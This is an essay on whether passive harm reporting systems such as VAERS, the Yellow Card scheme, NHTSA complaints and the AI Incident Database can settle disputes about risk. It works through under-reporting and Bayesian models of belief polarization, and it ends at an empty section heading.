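# Whether Harm Reports Can Settle Disputes About Risk: Drugs, Vaccines, Cars and AI

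## What harm reporting systems are and which disputes they are asked to settle

A harm reporting system collects reports of harm that a product is suspected of causing, usually without checking each report first. Governments run such systems for medicines, vaccines and cars, and a non-profit organisation runs one for artificial intelligence. Regulators use the reports to catch problems early. Other people often use them to try to win arguments about whether a product is safe, because a public file of thousands of reported injuries seems like the obvious place to find the answer.

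One long-running dispute is over deaths after vaccination. In the United States anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and anyone can search the reports. After the COVID-19 vaccines arrived in late 2020, opponents of vaccination presented the reported deaths as a count of people the vaccines had killed. The scientists who work with the system thought the deaths were mostly coincidental, because health workers had given priority to older and sicker people, some of whom would have died in the following weeks anyway. *What VAERS Can and Can't Do* quotes Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who oversaw VAERS at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1993 to 2004, as saying that the reports "simply represent something that happened after you got a vaccine." The dispute has since moved inside the government. In late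 2025 the director of the FDA's vaccine division attributed at least 10 of 96 reported child deaths to COVID-19 vaccines, a judgement that critics attacked in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*.

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Improving Public Understanding of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, more than six in ten US adults were unsure in August 2022 whether VAERS shows deaths caused by vaccines. The share who wrongly believed that it does had risen since January, as had the share who knew that it does not. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the centre, partly blames the system's name. In medicine, an "adverse event" is anything bad that happens after a treatment, whatever its cause, but few people outside medicine understand the term that way.

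### What a report contains, who files it and who reads it

The British system, the Yellow Card scheme, is older. The UK government set it up in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, describes its original purpose in *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* as early warning of possible hazards. According to MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*, a report needs only four things: the suspected drug, the suspected reaction, at least one detail about the patient, such as age or sex, and the name and address of the person reporting. MHRA would also like to know which other medicines the patient took in the previous three months, and whether the reaction came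 back when the patient took the drug again. That last detail is one of the few in a report that bears directly on whether the drug caused the reaction.

Doctors and other health professionals filed Yellow Cards for the first four decades, and patients have been able to file their own since 2005. By 2022, patients and the public were sending in 23% of reports, excluding those about COVID-19 vaccines, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* by Alison Cave, MHRA's chief safety officer. Cave put the usual intake at around 60,000 reports a year; MHRA assessed over 101,000 in 2024–25. Doctors, pharmacists and scientists at the agency read the reports and ask whether each event might have happened anyway. MHRA encourages people to report even when they are unsure of the cause, so many of the reported events are bound to be unrelated to the medicine.

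The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) opened in 1990, and the FDA runs it jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A report gives the vaccine, the date of vaccination, when the problem began, and the patient's illnesses, medicines and medical history. Patients and relatives may file reports. Health workers must report certain events, and manufacturers must report every event that comes to their attention, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it. Most reports concern mild problems such as fever or a sore arm, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, and staff seek further information on the serious ones. Nobody vets a report before it enters the database. In the early 2000s the anaesthesiologist James Laidler tested this by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Hulk. The report was accepted,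 and staff removed it only after contacting Laidler and getting his consent. His report was unusual, since obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports.

The way VAERS reports are shown to the public has changed twice recently. In May 2025 CDC and the FDA began to publish follow-up reports on existing cases, which raised the number of entries although no more people had fallen ill. In March 2026 the FDA launched a dashboard that displays VAERS reports beside those for drugs and cosmetics and adds new ones daily. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) points out that the duty to report and the way to do it stayed the same. Michelle Fiscus, a physician who advises the managers of US immunisation programmes, still expects more claims of vaccine injury, because more people will see the reports and the dashboard leaves out much of the narrative.

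The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, keeps a similar file of complaints about cars. The person complaining need not own the car. They describe the problem in their own words and, ideally, add the vehicle's identification number, photographs, repair orders or a police report. The complaint goes to the team responsible for that manufacturer, which reads its complaints daily. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019, judged that 32,482 needed a closer look, and opened 88 formal investigations. It also oversaw 966 recalls that year, and it says there were few investigations because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. The number of complaints has hardly changed since. The four quarters to March 2026 in NHTSA's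 *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* add up to 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. Staff weigh complaints together with the information manufacturers must send in, including claims of death or injury, warranty claims and how many of each model they have built.

The idea for the AI Incident Database came from aviation and road safety. It belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and its founders wanted a record of failures so that developers would not repeat them. Its own examples of an incident range from a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash. A report is typically a published article about the event, and editors group the articles into incidents. Anyone may submit a report, and the site asks people to submit when in doubt, but in practice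 a handful of people submit most of them. The site credits Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, with 902 new incidents; the next named contributor has 93. Atherton is also one of the two people who decide what goes in. MHRA can change a drug's warning label and NHTSA can press for a recall, but the database's editors can only publish reports and hope that engineers, researchers and officials take notice.

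### Passive and active surveillance

Yellow Card, VAERS and the NHTSA complaint file are passive systems, meaning that staff wait for somebody to notice a harm, suspect the product and report it. The AI Incident Database's editors search for articles, but they too depend on somebody having noticed the event and written about it.

Active surveillance searches the records of a defined population for cases. Robert Chen, a vaccine safety officer at the CDC, developed the main American example for vaccines, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on electronic health records that update weekly. Researchers identify everyone in those records who received a particular vaccine, count how many then developed the illness in question, and do the same for similar people who did not receive it. They count an illness whether or not anyone blamed the vaccine, and they know the size of the population they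 are studying, which researchers using a passive system usually do not.

Passive systems are worth keeping mainly because they cover a whole country and work fast. Clinical trials are too small to reveal a side effect that strikes one person in tens of thousands, and researchers searching health records need to know which illness to look for, which they can learn from VAERS reports. RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, is the standard example. By June 1999, nine months after approval, VAERS had received ten reports of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, in vaccinated infants. Those reports prompted an inquiry. CDC suspended use of the vaccine the next month, further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer then recalled the product.

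Designers of such systems accept false alarms in order to detect problems quickly. Ellenberg wrote in 1997 that in VAERS "sensitivity takes precedence over specificity". The system should catch as many true side effects as possible, even if it also collects many events that the vaccine did not cause. Reports collected this way are a poor basis for counting side effects. *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, which came out of a review the UK government commissioned in 2003, explains that some reported reactions are mistaken and that nobody knows how many genuine ones go unreported or how many patients took the medicine. Without reliable counts of reactions and patients, nobody can calculate a rate. The FDA gives much the same warning about its own database.

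### Prior, posterior, likelihood ratio, exposure, reporting rate and signal

The first three of these terms describe what a piece of evidence does to somebody's opinion. The others describe the reports.

- A *prior* is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing a piece of evidence. A paediatrician who sees one chance in a hundred that a new vaccine causes seizures has a prior of 1%.
- The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is true. If a harmful vaccine would be ten times as likely as a harmless one to produce the cluster of seizure reports now on the paediatrician's desk, the ratio is 10.
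- The *posterior* is how probable the person thinks the claim is after seeing the evidence. A prior of 1% and a ratio of 10 give a posterior of about 9%.
- *Exposure* is how much people used the product: doses given, miles driven, conversations held. A vaccine lot of 100,000 doses will normally draw more reports than a lot of 3,000, and campaigners who published lists of "hot lots" overlooked this.
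- The *reporting rate* is the share of harms that occurred which somebody reported. One study estimated that 47% of intussusception cases after RotaShield reached VAERS.
- A *signal* is a pattern in reports strong enough to call for a study, but not proof of cause. In April 2021, six reports of a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine led US regulators to suspend its use while they investigated.

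A large number of reports does not imply a large likelihood ratio. If a harmless product in equally wide use, with equal publicity, would have drawn about as many reports, the ratio is close to 1 and the total, however large, should not change anyone's view of the risk. The six clotting reports were much stronger evidence than thousands of reports of deaths among the elderly, because the disorder hardly ever occurs otherwise.

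### Four questions that one dispute can contain

Someone who posts the number of VAERS death reports and concludes that nobody should take the vaccine is claiming that the vaccine kills people, that it does so often, and that its benefits do not outweigh this harm. They may also be predicting that the worst is still to come. An opponent who replies that the deaths were coincidences has answered only part of this argument.

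Reports are most useful for settling whether an unusual harm happens at all. Besides the clotting disorder, Cave gives the example of calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes wounds that do not heal. A small number of Yellow Cards from patients taking warfarin, a drug against blood clots, prompted an extensive search, and the MHRA strengthened the product's warnings. When the harm is common anyway, as death in old age is, a report can hardly show whether the product caused it or the timing was a coincidence. The sceptics' claim can still be true. By May 2023, monitoring had identified nine deaths in the United States that investigators attributed to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, so the claim "a COVID-19 vaccine has killed people" was true of that product. The totals in circulation were still worthless as a count of such deaths.

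How often a harm happens is much harder to work out from reports, because the calculation requires both the true number of cases and the amount of exposure. Exposure is sometimes known, at least roughly. CDC had reliable figures for COVID-19 doses, and NHTSA knows how many cars of each model were made, though that is not the same as how far people drove them. The number of unreported cases is still unknown. Settling a dispute about frequency therefore usually requires active surveillance or a separate estimate of the reporting rate.

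Harm reports leave out most of what people need to judge whether a product is worth its risk, including benefits such as the strokes that warfarin prevents. The MHRA's new warning left the drug on the market and gave patients and doctors another risk to weigh. The issue is sharper for the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is rare and occurs most often in young men after a second dose. Two people can agree on its exact frequency and still disagree about whether a healthy man of twenty should be vaccinated. More reports of myocarditis would not settle their disagreement if they differ over how much protection he gains or how much risk is acceptable for the sake of others.

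Much of the dispute about AI is over whether something worse will happen later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommended a reporting system for harms from AI already in use. It also argued that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as on observed harms, and noted that experts disagree about how probable severe and irreversible harms are. A log of past incidents can inform that disagreement only if the parties agree on which small failures make a large one more likely. Otherwise, one side can treat a chatbot's bad advice as an early fault that will be fixed and the other can treat it as a sign of worse to come, and the log is consistent with both. A long period without reports of a harm is also weak evidence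 that a product is safe. The MHRA reminds its reporters that Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that mostly affects children, was linked to aspirin only eight decades after the drug went on sale.

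## Working out what the reports would have to show

Suppose one group thinks a vaccine often causes a serious illness and another thinks it rarely does. A count of reports can favour one group only if the two expected different counts. Each group therefore has to work out how many reports there would be if it were right, preferably before anyone counts them.

### The reports equation

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

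expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The harm rate is the share of doses (or miles, or conversations) that lead to the harm. If a million people take a drug, it injures one in 2,000 of them, and somebody reports a fifth of the injuries, the system should receive about 100 reports. Chance will usually move the figure by ten or so either way.

The equation covers only harms that the product caused. A real file also contains coincidental cases. To predict those, one has to add a second term, which is exposure times the rate at which the illness occurs anyway times the share of such cases that people report. Publicity can also change the reporting rate from one month to the next. But a more basic problem remains even if every report is genuine and the news has never mentioned the drug.

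Usually people know only the exposure and the number of reports. Dividing the reports by the exposure gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and many pairs of rates have the same product. A hundred reports from a million doses could mean that the harm follows one dose in 10,000 and people report every case. They could equally mean that it follows one dose in 1,000 and people report a tenth of the cases, or that it follows one in 100 and people report a hundredth.

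According to *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024), the statisticians Moreno and Giron set out this problem in 1998. If λ harms happen on average, and each is reported with probability p, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with an average of λp. The counts can be used to estimate λp, but not λ or p separately. This is a case of *partial identification*, in which the data narrow the answer to a set of possibilities and more data of the same kind cannot narrow it further.

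Statisticians can deal with under-reporting in two ways. They can find some places or periods where reporting was complete and use those as a check, or they can bring in outside information about one of the rates. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tested the second approach on diabetes visits. The test used full figures with everything except the inpatient visits hidden, to see whether a model could recover the true rate. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, a model that ignored the hidden visits scored 37,400. A model that allowed for them scored 749, close to the 450 obtained with the full figures. The method works only with enough prior information, such as a national reporting rate.

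That works when everybody accepts the reporting rate. If the two groups disagree about it, each will use its own figure and get its own answer. Comparing regions does not solve this either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which covers tuberculosis among other topics, warns that the model cannot determine on its own whether a factor affects the true number of cases or the reporting of them. Regions with more doctors may send in more reports because they have more illness or because they report it better.

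### When shared evidence brings opposed priors together

A mathematical result supports the hope that enough reports will settle a dispute. The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace it to the statistician Leonard Savage. A Bayesian is someone who updates a prior by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. Savage held in 1954 that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth if they gave it a probability above zero to begin with and the evidence is informative about it. Two Bayesians who meet these conditions and see the same evidence will therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they started.

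Harm reports can settle some disputes about risk. Suppose everyone knows that people report exactly a tenth of cases, and the dispute is over whether the harm follows one dose in 1,000 or one in 10,000. After 100,000 doses, we should expect ten reports if the higher rate is right and one if the lower rate is right. If ten arrive, that result is more than a million times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower. Someone who had given the higher rate a 0.1% chance would now give it about 99.9%.

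David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962. If two people agree about which events are possible and then watch the same endless stream of data, their predictions about the rest of the stream will merge. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a sceptic first expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, the sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 64% and the optimist at about 65%.

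Savage's conclusion requires both people to know how probable each observation would be if each claim were true. They know this for a coin, but for harm reports they would have to know the reporting rate. Blackwell and Dubins assume less, but they show only that people's predictions of future data merge. Two people can agree exactly on how many reports will arrive next year and still disagree about how many people the product has injured.

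### A hundred reports and two camps

Suppose a million people have received a vaccine, and there have been 100 reports of a serious harm. Assume the harm rate is either one in 1,000 ("common") or one in 10,000 ("rare"), and the reporting rate is either 10% or 100%. Before seeing any reports, camp A, which is worried about the vaccine, thinks there is a 70% chance that the harm is common and an 80% chance that people report 10% of cases. Camp B puts these chances at 30% and 20%. Both camps treat the harm rate and the reporting rate as independent, so each multiplies its probabilities to get the chance of a combination. For camp A, the chance of common harm with low reporting is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

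| Combination | Expected reports | Camp A before | Camp A after | Camp B before | Camp B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm, 10% reporting | 100 | 56% | 90% | 6% | 10% |
| Common harm, full reporting | 1,000 | 14% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Rare harm, 10% reporting | 10 | 24% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Rare harm, full reporting | 100 | 6% | 10% | 56% | 90% |

A count of 100 reports practically rules out the two combinations that predicted 1,000 and 10. The other two both predicted 100, so the count doesn't favour either, and each camp keeps its original ratio between them. Camp A had given 56% to the one with common harm and 6% to the other, so its probability of common harm is now 56/62, or about 90%. Camp B had those figures reversed, so its probability is now about 10%.

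The camps began 40 points apart and are now 80 points apart, although they saw the same number and made no mistakes. This is called belief polarization. Camp A thinks low reporting is four times as likely as full reporting, so for it 100 reports are four times as probable if the harm is common as if it is rare. For camp B they are only a quarter as probable, so the camps cannot use the same likelihood ratio for the count alone.

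More of the same data will not help. Ten times the doses would bring ten times the reports, as both remaining combinations imply, so the camps would stay at 90% and 10%. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem holds for them, since both expect another 100 reports from the next million doses, but this agreement about future reports brings them no closer on the question they care about.

An audit of the reporting rate would end the dispute. Investigators could take ten patients whose hospital records show the harm and look for them in the reporting system. If even one is missing, reporting is incomplete, and in this example the harm must be common. If all ten are there, the harm must be rare, because the chance of finding all ten under low reporting would be one in ten billion. Either way, one camp would have to accept nearly the other's estimate. In a real dispute, the answer may well lie in between.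 If the audit found a reporting rate like the 47% estimated for RotaShield, the harm rate would be about one in 4,700, and neither camp would have been right.

The camps also have to believe the auditors. Stults (2009), in *converging and diverging views*, reproduces a passage by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who warned that "convergence of views is not a general phenomenon". Jaynes argued that people hardly ever witness an event themselves and instead hear somebody's claim that it happened. Scientists agree quickly, he argued, because they rarely catch their colleagues in serious error, whereas in politics people expect to be deceived.

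Jaynes's example concerned a drug, and XYZ Homework's textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone* gives the numbers. A Mr N says on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true, but they disagree about how likely he would be to say so if it were false.

- The first viewer thinks the drug 90% likely to be safe and trusts Mr N, putting the chance of a false alarm at 1%. This viewer drops to 8%.
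- The second thinks the drug only 10% likely to be safe and puts the chance of a false alarm at 30%. This viewer drops to 3%.
- The third also starts at 90%, but is 99% sure that Mr N would raise the alarm anyway, and barely moves, to 89.9%.

Two of the viewers held the same opinion of the drug until Mr N spoke. But all three moved in the same direction, if only slightly. Distrust of this sort makes evidence worthless to a person, but it does not make the evidence support the opposite conclusion, as the reporting rate did for camp B.

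Distrust can still split a group permanently. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model (*Scientific Polarization*, 2017), researchers share all their results and want the same thing, but they give less weight to results from people whose beliefs are far from their own, and the group can settle into two stable camps. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, where doctors on each side have access to the other side's studies but discount them.

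### How much doubt about the evidence is enough

Camps A and B disagreed strongly about the reporting rate, but a lasting disagreement doesn't require that. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a vanishingly small doubt about how the evidence arises can be enough.

Applied to harm reports, their example has two analysts looking at the share of reports in which the illness began within a week of vaccination. The first is almost certain that this share will be extremely close to 70% if the vaccine is harmful and to 30% if it is not. The second is almost certain that it will be extremely close to 72% if the vaccine is harmful and to 28% if it is not. Each also allows a tiny chance that the share could be anything, in which case it would give no information about whether the vaccine is harmful.

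After an enormous number of reports, the share settles at 70%. The first analyst concludes that the vaccine is harmful. The second, who had almost ruled out a share of 70%, decides that the share must be uninformative and goes back to the prior. If their priors were one-third and two-thirds, they will end up at least about a third apart whatever the share turns out to be, and making the doubts smaller does not close the gap. Each analyst could have foreseen this, because each was nearly certain of learning the truth and that the other would not.

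The second analyst's behaviour looks odd, because most people who expected 72% would think 70% near enough. The result depends on how plausible people find figures other than the one they expected. If plausibility falls quickly with distance from the expected figure, as with a normal distribution, they agree in the end. If it falls slowly, as with a Pareto distribution, some disagreement remains. Acemoglu and colleagues think a slow decline is natural for people who doubt their own model. But the amount of disagreement then depends on how differently the two analysts read the evidence. Under their formula for one Pareto case, analysts who start with no disagreement end up 20 points apart if one expected 60% and the other 80%, but only about a fifth of a point apart if they expected 70% and 72%. The very small doubts cause large disagreements only when people sharply separate the figures they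 expected from the rest.

Another reassuring result in the same paper is that when the doubts are small, the two people's opinions come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. With 300 reports nobody can tell 70% from 72%, and both analysts would conclude that the vaccine is harmful. Their opinions separate only when there are several thousand reports, enough to measure the share to within about a percentage point.

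A more familiar version of the problem arises when there is far more evidence than anyone expected. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors looking for nuclear residue in a country suspected of a secret weapons programme. Finding residue at three sites would look like proof, but finding it at every site in the country would make people suspect the detector. Similarly, a very large number of harm reports can lead a reader who initially thought the risk was modest to doubt the reporting system before doubting the product.

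### Which disputes allow rational people to diverge

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when polarization is a sign of irrationality, as psychologists had long taken it to be. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about chess, and differ only over who is playing white, which is the fact that connects the board to the question of who is better.

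Jern and colleagues generalise this with a diagram of what causes what. They assume that both people accept the same diagram and the same probabilities for how each thing affects the next, and differ only in their priors about the things at the start of the chain. If everything that influences the evidence does so through the claim in dispute, the two people must move in the same direction, so they can neither diverge nor move towards each other from opposite sides. If something else also influences the evidence, they can diverge. The reporting rate is such an influence on harm reports, because it affects the count whether the harm is common or rare.

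To test whether divergence needs carefully chosen numbers, they filled in the three diagrams that allow it with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each setting, and gave two imaginary people different random priors. When they drew probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, the pair diverged in 8.0% to 10.0% of trials, depending on the diagram. When they drew mostly probabilities near 0 or 1, the range was 4.8% to 11.7%. These figures do not estimate how often people diverge in real disputes, because the probabilities were random and the simulation counted any shift larger than 0.00001. The results do suggest that examples like the 100 reports are not flukes.

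The extra unknown can also be the state of expert opinion. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more confident in their views. Jern and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose studies usually get the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but only half the time when it is wrong, because researchers lean towards what they already believe. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and 80% sure that the experts think otherwise. She can put the study that contradicts her view down to the researchers' bias, and in Jern and colleagues' calculation the two studies together move her to about 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite views, moves from 20% to about 12%. They do not claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the experiment does not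 rule it out. Someone who thinks that vaccine researchers share a bias could interpret a mixed set of vaccine studies in the same way.

Camps A and B moved apart on two questions at once, since camp A also went from 80% to 90% confidence that reporting is low, and camp B from 20% to 10%. The economist Tuval Danenberg proved in *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) that this can happen on any number of questions, and that the divergence can persist even with unlimited data. The evidence has to connect the questions without answering any of them. With two yes-or-no questions, lasting divergence on both requires evidence that shows the answers go together in the way the camps already pair them, without showing which pair is true. The count of 100 is evidence of this kind, since either the harm is common and reporting is poor, or the harm is rare and reporting is good.

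Whether the reports polarize the two camps depends on how beliefs about harm are paired with beliefs about reporting. Suppose the camp that fears the vaccine trusts the reporting system, so it puts the probability of common harm at 70% and of low reporting at 20%, while the other camp puts them at 30% and 80%. After the same 100 reports, the worried camp falls to 37% on common harm and the other camp rises to 63%, so they swap sides. Unfortunately, the opposite pairing, which polarizes the camps, is more likely in practice, because people who think a harm is common have to explain why so few reports have come in.

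Danenberg also shows that, in the long run, two Bayesians who see the same evidence must move in the same direction on every complete combination of answers. In the example, both camps become more confident of "common harm, poor reporting", camp A going from 56% to 90% and camp B from 6% to 10%. Both also become more confident of "rare harm, full reporting". The divergence appears only when somebody asks about one question at a time, as opinion surveys generally do. If people's beliefs about whole combinations kept moving in opposite directions, it would be harder to call those people rational. Evidence that decisively favours one side cannot sustain the divergence, which is why the audit ends it and further counting does not.

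### Dorst's objection

These models show that rational people can end up further apart. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that they leave out the most puzzling feature of real polarization, which is that people can predict it. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between graduate school at Oxford and at Harvard. Most Oxford students accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, and most Harvard students rejected it. Cohen had no view on it, but he could have predicted which view he would come to hold at each school.

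A standard Bayesian cannot be in that position, because the probability they give a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it later, weighted by how likely each one is. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst checks this with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 70% of the time. Heads has a 60% chance and would lower the probability that the coin is fair to 41.7%. Tails has a 40% chance and would raise it to 62.5%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the starting probability, so a Bayesian cannot expect the toss to raise or lower their probability on average.

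Camp A obeys the rule. Before the count, it saw a 62% chance of 100 reports, which would raise its confidence in common harm to 90%, a 14% chance of 1,000 reports, which would make it certain, and a 24% chance of ten reports, which would take it to zero. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 70%, where the camp started. The camp could not have known that the reports would strengthen its view, and it could have named in advance a result that would have made it abandon that view. Its confidence also rises only once, because after the first million doses it correctly predicts the reports from the next million and stays at 90%. The example can therefore explain why two groups remain far apart after years of reports, but not why two groups would drift further apart every year on the same sort of data, or why a group's members would grow more worried whatever the count is.

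Dorst's clearest numerical case is Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. Nathan is 50% confident that two claims, one about abortion and one about guns, are either both true or both false. Nathan also knows that nearly everybody who takes up politics comes to accept both claims or reject both, and so becomes confident that they are either both true or both false. On modest assumptions, the average of Nathan's possible future levels of confidence in this is at least 56%, whereas a standard Bayesian's average would have to equal the current 50%.

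A commenter on the essay suggested that people may choose their surroundings, so that liberals go to college rather than college making people liberal. Self-selection weakens the evidence from outsiders' predictions, since an outsider may only be detecting an existing leaning. It is a weaker objection to Cohen's case, where the person had no leaning and could still predict the change.

Dorst proposes that the cause is ambiguous evidence, which a person cannot be sure how to interpret, rather than irrationality. Someone who is shown a word with missing letters, and asked whether any real word fits, becomes certain if they find one. If they find nothing, they may have missed it, so Dorst thinks they should stay near 50%. If they find a word a quarter of the time and otherwise drop only to 45%, their average confidence afterwards is 59%, so they can expect to become more confident just by looking.

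A critic can reply that this person is making a mistake. If half of the puzzles have solutions and they find half of those, then finding nothing should lower their confidence that there is a solution to 33%, and the average returns to 50%. Dorst answers that people often cannot know how good they are at finding solutions that exist, and that it can then be rational to be unsure what the rational opinion is. Searching for flaws in an argument works the same way, and people find flaws more easily in arguments against what they already believe. If Dorst is right, two camps could read the same case reports carefully, each looking hardest for flaws in the reports that go against them, and their opinions could move steadily apart without either camp being unreasonable at any step.

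## Estimating how many harms go unreported

The audit that would end the dispute between camps A and B has to compare the reports with a second list of cases. That list can come from active surveillance, hospital records or a disease registry.

### Measuring a reporting rate

Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, used the health records of the Vaccine Safety Datalink as their second list. One harm they studied was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that usually starts soon after the injection. The Datalink had 5.14 cases per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and VAERS had 1.31 reports per million. Dividing 1.31 by 5.14 gives a reporting rate of about 25%.

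The numbers used in this division are uncertain. Patients in the Datalink had received only 584,103 doses of MMR, so the rate of 5.14 per million is based on just three people. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per million through chance alone, so the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 100%.

Another difference is that the Datalink rates use doses that patients received, whereas the VAERS rates mostly use doses that manufacturers shipped. Some shipped doses go to waste, so the comparison slightly underestimates the share of cases reported. The definition of a case matters even more. For one pneumococcal vaccine, the estimated share was 13% if a report had to meet a formal case definition or include a doctor's diagnosis, and 27% if it only had to mention the right symptoms.

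Sometimes both lists are incomplete. The 47% estimate for RotaShield came from a method for this situation called capture-recapture, which biologists also use to count wild animals. Suppose a reporting system has 100 cases, hospitals have 80, and 40 people are on both lists. The reporting system has 40 of the hospitals' 80 cases, so it probably has about half of all cases, and the total is about 200. This assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If the sickest patients tend to be on both, the method overestimates the reporting rate.

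### How much the rate varies

Miller and colleagues also studied Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The table shows some of their results. Its last column gives the number of patients each Datalink rate is based on, which for anaphylaxis is calculated from their rates and dose counts.

| Harm and vaccine | VAERS reports per million doses | Datalink cases per million doses | Reporting rate | Patients behind the Datalink rate |
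|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, MMR | 1.31 | 5.14 | 25% | 3 |
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 0.2 | 1.53 | 13% | 17 |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic flu | 1.6 | 2.11 | 76% | 3 |
| Guillain-Barré, seasonal flu | 0.59 | 4.94 | 12% | 14 |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, civilian men | 0.93 | 6.08 | 15% | 9 |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic flu, military men | 3.35 | 6.08 | 55% | 9 |
| Guillain-Barré, HPV (human papillomavirus) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 64% | 1 |

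Some of this spread is noise. One more patient in the Datalink would have halved the 64% figure for the HPV vaccine. Some of it probably reflects real differences in reporting. During the 2009 pandemic, health officials encouraged doctors to report, and the armed forces had their own reporting policy. Both groups of men in the table were aged 17 to 44 and had the same vaccine, but the reporting rate was more than three times as high for the soldiers. The figure for Guillain-Barré syndrome after seasonal flu vaccine may be low because the neurologists who treat the syndrome did not give the injection and may not know that the patient had one.

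Severity makes a much larger difference to whether a harm is reported. According to a 1995 study that Miller and colleagues cite, VAERS received reports of 68% of the polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after MMR.

The usual reference for medicines is *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which collected 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. Across the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% went unreported, so the reported share varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. In the 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85% unreported. More recent reviews mostly repeat the 2006 figure or something close to it.

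Severe reactions can go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets, and it is often fatal. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, describe a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years, of which only 4%, or about 27, had been reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, however, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report. A hospital that studies its own severe reactions probably reports them more carefully than most, so the Canadian figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

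The lowest estimate comes from a maker of eye drops in Mexico. For *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who work for the company, had 246 glaucoma patients telephoned three times each over 60 days and recorded 94 reactions. In five and a half years the company had received 75 reports about the same drops, from sales of about 195 million daily doses, which implies that about one reaction in 17,000 was reported. All 94 reactions in the telephone study were mild, and four-fifths were eye irritation, which the product information already mentions, so it would be absurd to apply this rate to serious harms such as blindness.

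Reporting also changes over time. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with a prescription in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Most of the growth was in non-serious reports from consumers, probably because a European rule now required drug companies to forward them. Reports of serious reactions stayed at around three per 10,000 patients. Multiplying all German reports by a factor based on the 94% would therefore have wrongly suggested that drug injuries doubled in a year. Dubrall and colleagues think that most older estimates of under-reporting are now out of date.

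### Why people do not report

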